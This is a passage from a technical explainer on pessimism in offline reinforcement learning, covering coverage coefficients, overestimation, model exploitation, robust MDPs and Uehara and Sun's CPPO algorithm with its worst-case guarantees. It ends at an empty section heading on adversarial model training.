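# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning as optimization against the worst model consistent with the data

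## Learning from a fixed dataset and the problem of poorly covered states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent acts, its environment changes in response, and the agent collects rewards. Most of the field's well-known successes relied on trial and error in a simulator, where a bad decision wastes only computing time. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must instead learn from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, with no further contact with the environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists adaptive clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems among the uses. In all of these, the environment includes people. Nobody has an accurate simulator of them, and letting a half-trained algorithm experiment on them can do harm.

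A fixed dataset usually covers some situations thousands of times and others hardly at all. An algorithm that picks whatever looks best will often pick something the data barely cover, because a few lucky outcomes can make a bad option look excellent. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means valuing a way of acting below its best estimate where the data leave its value uncertain. The most literal version considers every model of the environment that fits the data and chooses the way of acting whose worst result across those models is best.

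### States, actions and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). In a state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$. The transition function $P$ gives the probability distribution of $s'$, written $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action.

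The quality of a policy is its expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 in this case. The same number serves as a rough measure of how many steps ahead matter.

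Two functions break the return down by situation. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted return of $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\right].$$

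Someone who knows $P$ and $r$ can solve this equation by starting from any guess for $Q^{*}$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Finding the best policy in a known environment therefore requires only computation, though sometimes a great deal of it. Computation alone is not enough in the offline problem, because $P$ is unknown and the agent cannot collect new data to learn about it.

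### The dataset and its coverage

The agent has only a list of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. These come from an earlier decision-maker, such as doctors at a hospital or last year's version of a recommendation system. The goal is a policy that does well in the real environment, preferably better than that earlier decision-maker.

Offline learning therefore involves answering "what if" questions, as Levine, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2020) put it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that differs from the recorded behaviour will take different actions, which lead to different states, so the learner has to apply its estimates to a different distribution of situations from the one that produced them. They add that the act of maximizing is itself a subtler cause of this mismatch.

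Coverage is the name for how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. The usual way to put a number on it is the concentrability coefficient. Write $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the discounted share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends on the pair $(s,a)$, and $d^{D}(s,a)$ for that pair's share of the data. Then

$$C_{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}.$$

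A policy that spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data has a coefficient of at least 100. If the policy ever visits a pair that has no chance of appearing in the data, the coefficient is infinite.

A dataset usually doesn't cover every policy well, so an offline method has to work with partial coverage. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, points out that in a game like Go nearly every position is reachable under some policy, so data covering every policy would have to include nearly all positions. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment shaped like a tree, in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and 20 steps there are about a million paths, and however the data is collected, at least one path will have a coefficient of a million or more. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*,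 call full coverage unrealistic and also unnecessary, since the aim is to find one good policy, not to estimate the value of every policy accurately.

### Filling the gaps: models and bootstrapping

One way to answer "what if" questions is to fit a dynamics model, a learned predictor of the next state (and often the reward) given a state and an action. The standard fitting method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable:

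$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_{T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log T(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i).$$

With a small number of states, the model can be fitted by counting. If the dataset contains a state-action pair 50 times and 40 of those led to a particular next state, the fitted probability is 0.8. If the dataset contains another pair once, the fitted model predicts that the one observed outcome happens every time. Planning with the fitted model treats these two predictions alike. For a pair with no data, the counting formula is undefined, and Chi and colleagues make every next state equally likely as a placeholder. A neural network extrapolates from other pairs to make a specific prediction for such a pair. That extrapolation can be quite good, and it's a large part of why people use learned models, but the prediction doesn't indicate how much data supports it.

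*RENEW* (2026) describes the usual way an agent learns from a model. The agent generates synthetic rollouts and improves its policy on them without interacting with the environment. A rollout is a sequence of imagined steps, and at each step the policy picks an action and the model predicts the next state. Errors accumulate across steps. If the prediction at step three is wrong, the rollout enters a state that the real environment might never have produced, and the model predicts step four from that state.

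The alternative is to skip the dynamics model and fit the Q-function directly, by bootstrapping: estimating the value of a state from the estimated value of the state that follows it. For a recorded transition the fitting target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a').$$

The reward and the next state in this formula come from the data, but the value of the next state is the learner's own current estimate. If that estimate is too high, the error passes back to every state that leads there. Jiang and Xie quote a classical bound showing that if an estimated Q-function violates the Bellman equation by at most $\epsilon$ at every state and action, its values can still be off by as much as $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. They also cite Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, who showed in 1996 that repeated fitting of this kind can diverge even with infinite data and a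 class of functions that contains the true answer.

### Why maximizing selects overestimates

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors overestimated actions, so estimation errors matter more than they would if they were as likely to help as to hurt. Suppose each of ten actions gives a reward of 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, and the dataset contains four tries of each. Each action's average reward is an unbiased estimate of its true value, 0.5. But any given action has a 5 in 16 chance of showing three or more successes, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 98%. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will therefore almost always expect a reward of 0.75 or more from an action worth 0.5.

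Bootstrapping makes this worse because the target above also contains a maximum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the maximization selects overestimated values and bootstrapping then propagates the error, and that in the offline case the selected action may never have been taken in that state.

An agent that can still interact with its environment can correct its overestimates. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, receives less reward than expected, and lowers the estimate. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) attributes the greater severity of overestimation offline to the lack of this correction. The estimate stays too high, and the agent discovers the error only after deployment.

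When the overestimate comes from a learned dynamics model, this is called model exploitation, meaning that a policy scores well in the model by using the model's errors. It does not require any intent to cheat, because optimization searches over policies, and those that benefit from the model's errors rank higher than they should.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, turned this into a formal definition. A learned model $\hat{T}$ is exploitable with respect to the true transition function $T$ if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

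$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi).$$

This means that one policy has a higher return in the true environment, while the other has a higher return in the model. The definition mirrors an earlier one for reward hacking, where the two rankings come from two reward functions instead of two transition functions. They then proved that, if the agent may choose among all policies, including ones whose rule changes over time, such a reversal always exists unless one of the two transition functions gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. They also found that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of time-independent policies. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't reliably help either, because the conditions that make it possible to avoid reward hacking on such a list are not enough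 to avoid model exploitation.

The theorem guarantees that the learned model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. These might be two policies that no planner would ever choose, or two whose returns differ by a negligible amount. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also give a weaker definition of exploitation, with a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and a planning horizon short enough to rule out exploitation in that weaker sense. The result is therefore no reason to give up on learned models, but it does suggest that better prediction alone will reduce the problem without removing it, and that a method needs some rule for what to do where the model is unreliable.

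### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers encountered the problem of unreliable models well before offline reinforcement learning had its current name. They planned with transition probabilities estimated from records, and the resulting policies were very sensitive to errors in those estimates. Satia and Lave considered uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. The modern theory of robust MDPs goes back to Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) and Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming*, a 2002 technical report that became a journal article in 2005.

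A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set of possible ones. It can be pictured as a game in which the planner commits to a policy, and an imaginary adversary (often called "nature") then picks the transition function in the set that gives that policy the lowest return. The planner tries to find the policy with the highest worst-case return.

For an arbitrary set this problem is strongly NP-hard, so in general there is no hope of an efficient exact method. What makes it manageable is an assumption about the shape of the set, rectangularity. In its simplest version, there is a separate set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of next-state distributions for each state and action, and the adversary picks from each one separately. Iyengar describes it as a form of independence: what the adversary picks at one state-action pair does not limit what it can pick later. The Bellman equation then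 survives with one change,

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right],$$

and the planner can solve it one state at a time. In a shorter conference version, Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that for suitable sets the extra computing cost over ordinary planning is only a logarithmic factor.

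Assuming rectangularity can make the worst case too pessimistic. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates this with a small MDP. From a starting state, action $a_1$ leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one, while $a_2$ leads to the good state with probability $1-p$. Both states then lead back to the start. If $p$ can be anything between 0 and 1, an agent that chooses between the actions by flipping a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. But an adversary that picks $p$ separately for each action can set $p=0$ for $a_1$ and $p=1$ for $a_2$, so that no policy ever reaches the good state. No single value of $p$ produces that environment, but the rectangular set includes it because rectangularity ignores the link between the two actions. The same problem occurs on a larger scale whenever a common cause, such as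 a patient's underlying health, affects many transitions.

### When the data define the set

In much of the literature on robust MDPs, a designer chooses the set of transition functions. Chi and colleagues present the typical construction, in which the set contains every transition function within a distance $\sigma$ of a nominal one at every state and action. The distance $\sigma$ represents how much the deployment environment might differ from the training environment. The designer sets it by judgement, and collecting more samples from the training environment does not change it.

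In the offline version, the set consists of the models that fit the dataset about as well as the best-fitting model does. This data-consistent set is also called a version space or an uncertainty set. It is narrow where the dataset has many transitions and wide where it has few, and it shrinks as data are added. It represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, rather than randomness in the environment.

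The two versions partly overlap. One of the sets in Nilim and El Ghaoui's conference paper is a likelihood region, the set of all transition functions whose log-likelihood on the observed frequencies stays above a threshold. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) likewise derives a confidence region from an observed history. The designer still has to choose the threshold, but this is a much smaller choice than specifying the whole set by hand. With large learned models, predictions at different states share the same parameters, so the set of well-fitting models is generally not rectangular, and the state-by-state equation above no longer solves the problem exactly.

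### A running example

The problem can be shown with one state and three actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The dataset records the following.

| Action | Times tried | Mean reward | Interval for the true mean | Concentrability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.50 | [0.468, 0.532] | 1.1 |
| B | 100 | 0.60 | [0.50, 0.70] | 11 |
| C | 4 | 0.75 | [0.25, 1.00] | 276 |

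The intervals extend $1/\sqrt{n}$ to either side of the mean, where $n$ is the number of tries, and C's interval is cut off at 1 because no mean reward can exceed 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its true value, each interval has at least a 73% chance of containing the true mean. That confidence level is low because the width was chosen to give round numbers; 95% confidence would require intervals about 36% wider. The last column gives the coefficient of a policy that always takes the given action, which in a one-state problem is the inverse of that action's share of the 1,104 records.

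Here a model of the environment consists of three numbers, the true means of A, B and C. The data-consistent set contains every combination in which each number lies in its interval. This set is rectangular because the value of one action doesn't restrict the values of the others.

An agent that trusts the estimates picks C because it succeeded in three of four tries. An action with a true mean of 0.50 would do at least that well 31% of the time. With one success fewer, C's estimate would have equaled A's. Jiang and Xie introduce pessimism with nearly the same example, in which an action with few samples has the highest point estimate and a good, well-sampled action goes unused. The data don't rule out that C is the best of the three.

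Researchers hold three main positions on what an agent should do in this situation. The first is to plan for the worst model in the data-consistent set, the maximin approach that *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) takes as its starting point. The second is to keep a single best estimate and penalize uncertainty, as the algorithms MOReL and MOPO do. These algorithms rest on the principle, as *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) summarizes it, that not all of a model's predictions are equally reliable. The third is to average over the plausible models, weighting each by its probability given the data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this approach in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, arguing that heavy pessimism gives up too much generalization.

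## Planning for the least favourable model that fits the data

The clearest version of the maximin approach is Constrained Pessimistic Policy Optimization (CPPO), from Uehara and Sun's *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021). They designed it more for mathematical analysis than for everyday use. They proved that if the true environment is among the candidate models, CPPO finds a policy nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover nothing else. However, Jiang and Xie explain that the standard guarantees for an agent that trusts its best estimates require data that cover every policy under consideration, because the agent might overrate any badly covered policy and pick it.

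### The objective and the set of models

The learner starts with $n$ recorded transitions and a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate transition functions. To simplify the analysis, Uehara and Sun assume that the transitions are independent draws and that the reward is known and lies between 0 and 1, so only the transition function is uncertain. Write $J_P(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ when $P$ governs the environment, $P^*$ for the true transition function, and $\hat{P}$ for the maximum-likelihood model in $\mathcal{M}$. CPPO returns the policy

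$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{M}_D} J_P(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_D$ is the data-consistent set.

Uehara and Sun define this set in two ways. One uses total variation distance, written TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. A model belongs to the set if its squared distance from $\hat{P}$, averaged over the recorded state-action pairs, is at most $\xi$:

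$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{TV}\big(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s_i,a_i),\, P(\cdot \mid s_i,a_i)\big)^2 \le \xi.$$

The other definition uses the likelihood directly. A model belongs to the set if its average log-likelihood on the data is within a margin $\zeta$ of the best in the class:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i) \;\ge\; \max_{P' \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P'(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i) - \zeta.$$

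This is usually easier to compute because it needs only the probability each model assigns to the observed data, not a distance between two distributions.

### How far the adversary can go

Both definitions average over the data, so a model can be badly wrong about a rare state-action pair and still belong to the set. If the adversary puts all of the allowed error $\xi$ on one pair that makes up a share $p$ of the data, it can shift the prediction there by a total variation of $\sqrt{\xi/p}$, up to the maximum of 1. With $\xi = 0.01$, the largest possible shifts are as follows.

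| Pair's share of the data | Largest possible shift in the prediction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 4% | 0.50 |
| 1% or less | 1 (no limit) |

The adversary can move 14% of the probability from good next states to bad ones for a state-action pair that makes up half the data, but for a pair that makes up only 1%, it can choose a model in which the action always leads to the worst state in the environment.

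Uehara and Sun make the budget $\xi$ proportional to $\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)/n$, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of candidate models and $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts. Doubling the dataset roughly halves the budget. A state-action pair with $k$ records makes up $k/n$ of the dataset, so the $n$ cancels and the largest shift the adversary can make there is about $\sqrt{\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)/k}$, leaving out a constant. With a million candidate models and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 17. The budget then doesn't limit the adversary at any pair with 17 records or fewer, whether the whole dataset has a thousand transitions or a billion.

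Two constraints limit the adversary. It can only pick models from $\mathcal{M}$, and if predictions at different states share parameters, $\mathcal{M}$ may contain no model that is wrong at only one state-action pair. It also has a single budget for all pairs. If a shift did equal harm everywhere, the adversary would do best to shift each pair in proportion to $d^{\pi}(s,a)/d^{D}(s,a)$, the ratio whose maximum is the concentrability coefficient.

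The same calculation applies to the running example, where the uncertain quantities are the mean rewards of three actions. We set $\xi = 1/1104$, one divided by the number of records. If a policy always takes one action, the adversary can lower that action's mean by up to $\sqrt{\xi C_\pi}$, where $C_\pi$ is the policy's concentrability coefficient. This is 0.032 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.50 for C, so the worst-case returns are 0.468, 0.50 and 0.25. These are the lower ends of the intervals given earlier. The rule picks B, although C has the highest estimate and A has by far the most data.

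When the adversary has to split a shared budget between actions, mixing them can improve the worst case. A policy that takes B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time has a worst-case return of about 0.512, slightly better than B alone. If each action has its own interval, as in the original version of the example, the adversary can lower both means fully at once. The mixture then gets only 0.475, and B alone is best.

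### Why the worst case gives a guarantee

Let $\underline{J}(\pi)$ be the lowest return of $\pi$ under any model in the set, and write $J(\pi)$ for its true return. If the set contains the true model, then $\underline{J}(\pi) \le J(\pi)$ for every policy, because a minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any one of its members. Now take any comparator policy $\pi_c$. It follows that

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; J(\pi_c) - \underline{J}(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; J(\pi_c) - \underline{J}(\pi_c).$$

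The first inequality holds because $\underline{J}(\hat{\pi})$ is a lower bound on $J(\hat{\pi})$. The second holds because CPPO chooses $\hat{\pi}$ to maximize worst-case return, so $\pi_c$ cannot have a higher one.

This argument provides most of the justification for worst-case planning. The right-hand side is the error in evaluating the comparator, and it does not involve the learned policy. An agent that trusts its estimates can perform much worse than the comparator because it overestimated the value of the policy it picked. CPPO avoids this failure because it scores every policy at or below its true value. It can fall short only by underestimating a good policy, and it severely underestimates a policy only when the data leave that policy's value uncertain.

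In the running example, if all three true means lie in their intervals, the loss against A is at most $0.532 - 0.468 = 0.064$. The same formula gives a bound of 0.75 against C, which is nearly useless, as expected from four records.

To turn the inequality into a rate, Uehara and Sun need three more steps.

1. The set contains the true model. Standard results on maximum likelihood show that, with high probability, the average squared total variation between $\hat{P}$ and $P^*$ is at most a constant times $\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)/n$. Choosing $\xi$ of this size, with a large enough constant, keeps $P^*$ in the set.

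2. Every model in the set is close to the truth under the distribution that produced the data. Any such model $P$ is within $\xi$ of $\hat{P}$, and so is $P^*$. Since $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$, the average squared distance between $P$ and $P^*$ on the recorded pairs is at most $4\xi$. Uehara and Sun then use Bernstein's inequality to pass from the recorded pairs to the distribution behind them. This inequality is tighter when the averaged quantity has a small variance. Here a small average implies a small variance, so the bound stays proportional to $\xi$.

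3. Being close on the data implies being close on the comparator's path. For any model $P$,

$$J_{P^*}(\pi_c) - J_P(\pi_c) \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_c}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P(\cdot \mid s,a), P^*(\cdot \mid s,a))\big].$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects that a wrong next state can cost as much as the largest possible return. The other reflects that an error can occur at each of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The expectation runs over the pairs that the comparator visits, whereas step 2 controls the error over the pairs in the data. To connect them, Uehara and Sun introduce a new coefficient:

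$$C^{\dagger}_{\pi_c} = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_c}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P, P^*)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P, P^*)^2\big]}.$$

Theorem 1 combines these steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for all comparators at once,

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{c_3}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}_{\pi_c}\,\ln(c_2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants that do not depend on the problem. Four times as much data halves the bound.

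The bound is too loose to predict how much data a real project needs. With the constants set to 1, a million models, $\delta = 0.05$, a coefficient of 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, getting within 10 points of the comparator would take about 170 million transitions when the largest possible return is 100. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same relative accuracy would take 1.7 million. The theorem is more useful for showing that the bound does not depend on the number of states, the number of policies or the coverage of any policy other than the comparator.

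Because it searches over models, the agent also doesn't need to know how well the data cover each policy. Jiang and Xie discuss a simpler scheme in which the agent subtracts an error bound from each policy's estimated return and picks the policy with the highest result. This scheme has the same kind of guarantee, but the error bound depends on the policy's concentrability coefficient, which depends on where the policy would go in the real environment, and the agent doesn't know that. In CPPO, the minimization over models automatically lowers the estimated value of poorly covered policies, and the coefficient appears only in the analysis.

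### Why the true model and partial coverage are enough

Theorem 1's main assumptions are that $\mathcal{M}$ contains the true transition function (realizability) and that the data cover a good comparator policy. Methods that fit a Q-function usually need stronger assumptions. Classical guarantees for fitted Q-iteration, the basic method of this kind, require data that cover all policies. They also require Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class must give another function in the class. Enlarging the function class can break this condition, whereas enlarging a class of models never removes the true one and only slightly increases the logarithm in the bound.

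The difference comes from what a single transition contains. A candidate model predicts the next state, which is in the dataset, so checking the model is ordinary supervised learning. A candidate Q-function predicts a sum of future rewards, which no single transition contains, so the learner has to check it by bootstrapping. Randomness in the next state distorts that check unless a second class of functions corrects for it. Jiang and Xie report that Foster and colleagues proved in 2021 that some extra assumption is necessary, because a class containing the correct Q-function, together with ordinary coverage of a policy, is not enough even to estimate that policy's return with a reasonable amount of data.

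Uehara and Sun acknowledge that realizability is a stronger assumption for models than for value functions. A model must correctly predict the whole distribution of the next state, including details that don't affect reward. If no candidate model does, the worst-case return may no longer be a lower bound on the policy's true return.

The coefficient $C^{\dagger}$ is also never larger than the concentrability coefficient, and it can be much smaller, because it is large only if some model in the class is accurate on the data and wrong where the comparator goes. Suppose that only the friction in a robot arm's joints is unknown. A wrong friction value produces errors in almost every movement, so it would fit the data poorly even if the comparator makes movements that nobody recorded. The concentrability coefficient would be infinite here, while $C^{\dagger}$ could be small. The two coefficients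 are equal when the class contains every possible transition function on a finite set of states. In that case, Uehara and Sun's bound also replaces $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$ with a term that grows like $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$, the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a problem with 100 states and 4 actions.

Structure in the environment can shrink both terms. In a low-rank MDP, the probability of moving to $s'$ has the form $\mu^*(s')^{\top}\phi^*(s,a)$, where $\phi^*$ describes each state-action pair by a short list of $d$ numbers, its features. The learner knows neither function and has to find both. A special case is an environment with a few hidden situations, where the state and action determine the chance of each situation, and the situation determines what happens next. Uehara and Sun show that CPPO then needs the data to cover every direction in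 feature space that the comparator uses, as measured by

$$\sup_{x \in \mathbb{R}^d} \frac{x^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_c}}[\phi^*\phi^{*\top}]\,x}{x^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}[\phi^*\phi^{*\top}]\,x}.$$

This can be finite even if the comparator visits states that never occur in the data, as long as those states' features are combinations of features that do occur. However good the features are, the low-rank result also requires that the recorded policy had some chance of taking each action the comparator would take.

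In a factored MDP, the state consists of several variables, and the next value of each depends on the action and a few of the current variables, called its parents. With 20 binary variables, two parents per variable and two actions, there are about a million states. A complete transition table has about 2.2 trillion entries, while the factored description needs 320. If the dataset contains every state-action pair equally often, and the comparator spends all its time taking one action in one state, the ordinary concentrability coefficient is about 2.1 million. The factored version, which compares frequencies only over each variable's parents and the action, is 8. To get this improvement, Uehara and Sun give every variable its own limit $\xi_i$. They also assume that the learner knows each variable's parents, which would be the hard part in many applications.

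### The dispute over the likelihood version

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) state in a footnote to *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the analysis of CPPO's likelihood version is incorrect, naming Lemmas 6 and 7 but giving no reason. Theorem 1 concerns the total variation version, and its proof does not use these lemmas. The results for infinite classes of models do depend on them, including one for environments whose transition function is a weighted combination of known components.

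Lemma 7 shows that the true model stays in the set with high probability. For a finite class, consider the ratio of the likelihood a wrong model gives the data to the likelihood under the true model. The expected value of this ratio is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $|\mathcal{M}|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal{M}|$. By a union bound, the probability that any model beats the truth by more than $\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$ in total log-likelihood is at most $\delta$. A margin of $\zeta = \ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)/n$ per transition is therefore enough. Lemma 6 covers the other direction, that a model far from the truth loses likelihood as data accumulate. It follows from a similar argument with the square root of the ratio, and both arguments are sound for finite classes.

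For infinite classes, Uehara and Sun cover the class with finitely many narrow bands and apply the argument to the upper edge of each band. The printed proofs contain two slips here. An upper edge is not a probability distribution, because its total mass can be as high as $1 + 1/n$. Over $n$ transitions this adds a factor of at most $(1+1/n)^n$, which is less than $e \approx 2.72$. The statement of Lemma 7 omits this factor, and the proof of Lemma 6 applies a result about probability distributions to the upper edges without adjusting for the extra mass. Changing constants repairs both slips without affecting the rate. A more serious restriction is that the state space must have finite volume, because the width of the bands depends on that volume. Strictly speaking, this rules out models that predict the next state with Gaussian noise, as most neural-network models in this field do.

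So the criticism seems right about details of the proofs, but the result still seems to hold. Jiang and Xie (2025) present the same likelihood-based set and say it has a guarantee similar to the one for value functions.

Chen and colleagues offer a theorem of their own. Their set contains the models whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\hat{P}$, another measure of the difference between distributions, is at most $\epsilon$. Assuming that this set contains the true model with high probability, they bound the loss by

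$$\frac{\sqrt{C^{\dagger}_{\pi_c}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{4\epsilon + c\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\Phi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\ln(2|\Phi|/\delta)}{n}\right)},$$

where $|\Phi|$ is the number of models in the set. Because of the inner square root, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for CPPO. The slower rate comes from the step that passes from the recorded pairs to their distribution. Chen and colleagues bound the variance there by 1, where Uehara and Sun use the fact that it is small. With that sharper step, the new set should have the faster rate too, as long as $\epsilon$ shrinks like $1/n$.

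Whether $\epsilon$ can shrink like that depends on the problem. For environments with finitely many states, Chen and colleagues derive an $\epsilon$ proportional to the number of distinct state-action pairs in the data divided by $n$, times a logarithm, which falls as the same pairs recur. Their result for continuous states and Gaussian models has a similar form, but it assumes that the number of records at every pair grows without limit. In continuous data almost no pair occurs twice, so the formula is of little use for the robotics tasks on which they test their algorithm.

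### Whether the worst case is lower than it has to be

When rewards can't be negative, zero is a valid lower bound on any policy's return, but it may be too low to be useful. In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) asked how high a reliable estimate can be. They studied environments with finitely many states, measured a policy by its long-run average reward, and allowed the data to be a single trajectory from an unknown policy. They say an estimate "disappoints" if it is higher than the evaluated policy's true average reward, and they required the probability of disappointment to fall exponentially, at a chosen rate, as the trajectory gets longer.

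Evaluating the policy under the worst model in a suitable set meets this requirement. The set contains the models whose predicted frequencies of state, action and next state are close enough to the observed ones, as measured by a form of relative entropy. Li and colleagues proved that no other estimate with the same reliability is less conservative, at least in the limit of long trajectories.

The requirement is demanding, though. The radius of their set stays fixed as data accumulate, because making the probability of disappointment decay faster requires a permanently larger safety margin. CPPO's set shrinks, so its worst-case return approaches the true return of any well-covered policy. The optimality result supports worst-case evaluation for people who want very few disappointments, but the support is weaker for those who would accept some in exchange for a higher average.

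### The cost of computing the worst case

The most serious practical objection to CPPO is that nobody knows how to run it at scale. Uehara and Sun themselves write that the maximin step is not computationally efficient. Because all states share one budget, how far the adversary can change the model at one state depends on how far it has changed it at the others. The set is therefore not rectangular, and the planner can't work through it one state at a time. Planning over such sets is NP-hard in general, a result that Li and colleagues credit to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. Even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard.

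Giving each state-action pair its own limit would restore rectangularity but be much more pessimistic. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with 1% of the data, and $\xi = 0.01$. With a shared budget, the adversary can change any one prediction completely or shift all 100 by 0.1. The smallest rectangular set that contains all these options lets it change all 100 predictions completely at once.

Li and colleagues address the non-rectangular problem directly. Given a subroutine that finds the approximate worst case for a fixed policy, their algorithm finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$. The subroutine they use is a randomized search whose running time grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, which rules the method out for large environments. It performed well against other methods on standard test problems.

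Another way to make the problem easier is to take the worst case over value functions instead of models. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) collect, for each policy, all the candidate Q-functions that approximately satisfy that policy's Bellman equation on the data. They take the lowest value that any of these functions gives to the starting state, and choose the policy for which this value is highest. The lower-bound argument still works, and the loss again depends on how well the data cover the comparator. The bound also includes the logarithm of the number of policies, and the analysis needs a version of Bellman completeness. In return, the method is less pessimistic than earlier ones that subtract a penalty at every state. Those penalties build up along a trajectory, while Xie and colleagues minimize once, at the start,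 over functions that must be consistent from one step to the next. When the transition function is linear in $d$ known features and there are few actions, this reduces the data required by a factor of about $d$ compared with the best earlier bound.

Xie and colleagues also give a practical version of their method, which alternates between finding the most pessimistic Q-function for the current policy and gradually shifting the policy towards actions with high values under that function. When the Q-functions are linear in known features, finding the most pessimistic one is a convex problem that standard software can solve. With neural networks, it becomes a difficult minimax problem again. Jiang and Xie examined whether the same alternating scheme could solve the maximin problem over models, assuming a subroutine that finds the worst model for any given policy. Their proof works only if the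 models differ in rewards alone. When the models differ in transitions, each new adversarial model changes which states a policy visits, and the errors from successive rounds no longer cancel. They leave this case open.

Computing the exact CPPO policy is therefore infeasible for the large neural-network models that people use in practice. Algorithms such as RAMBO and Chen and colleagues' ROMBRL approximate it by training a policy and an adversarial model against each other with gradient steps.

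## Training a policy against an adversarial model

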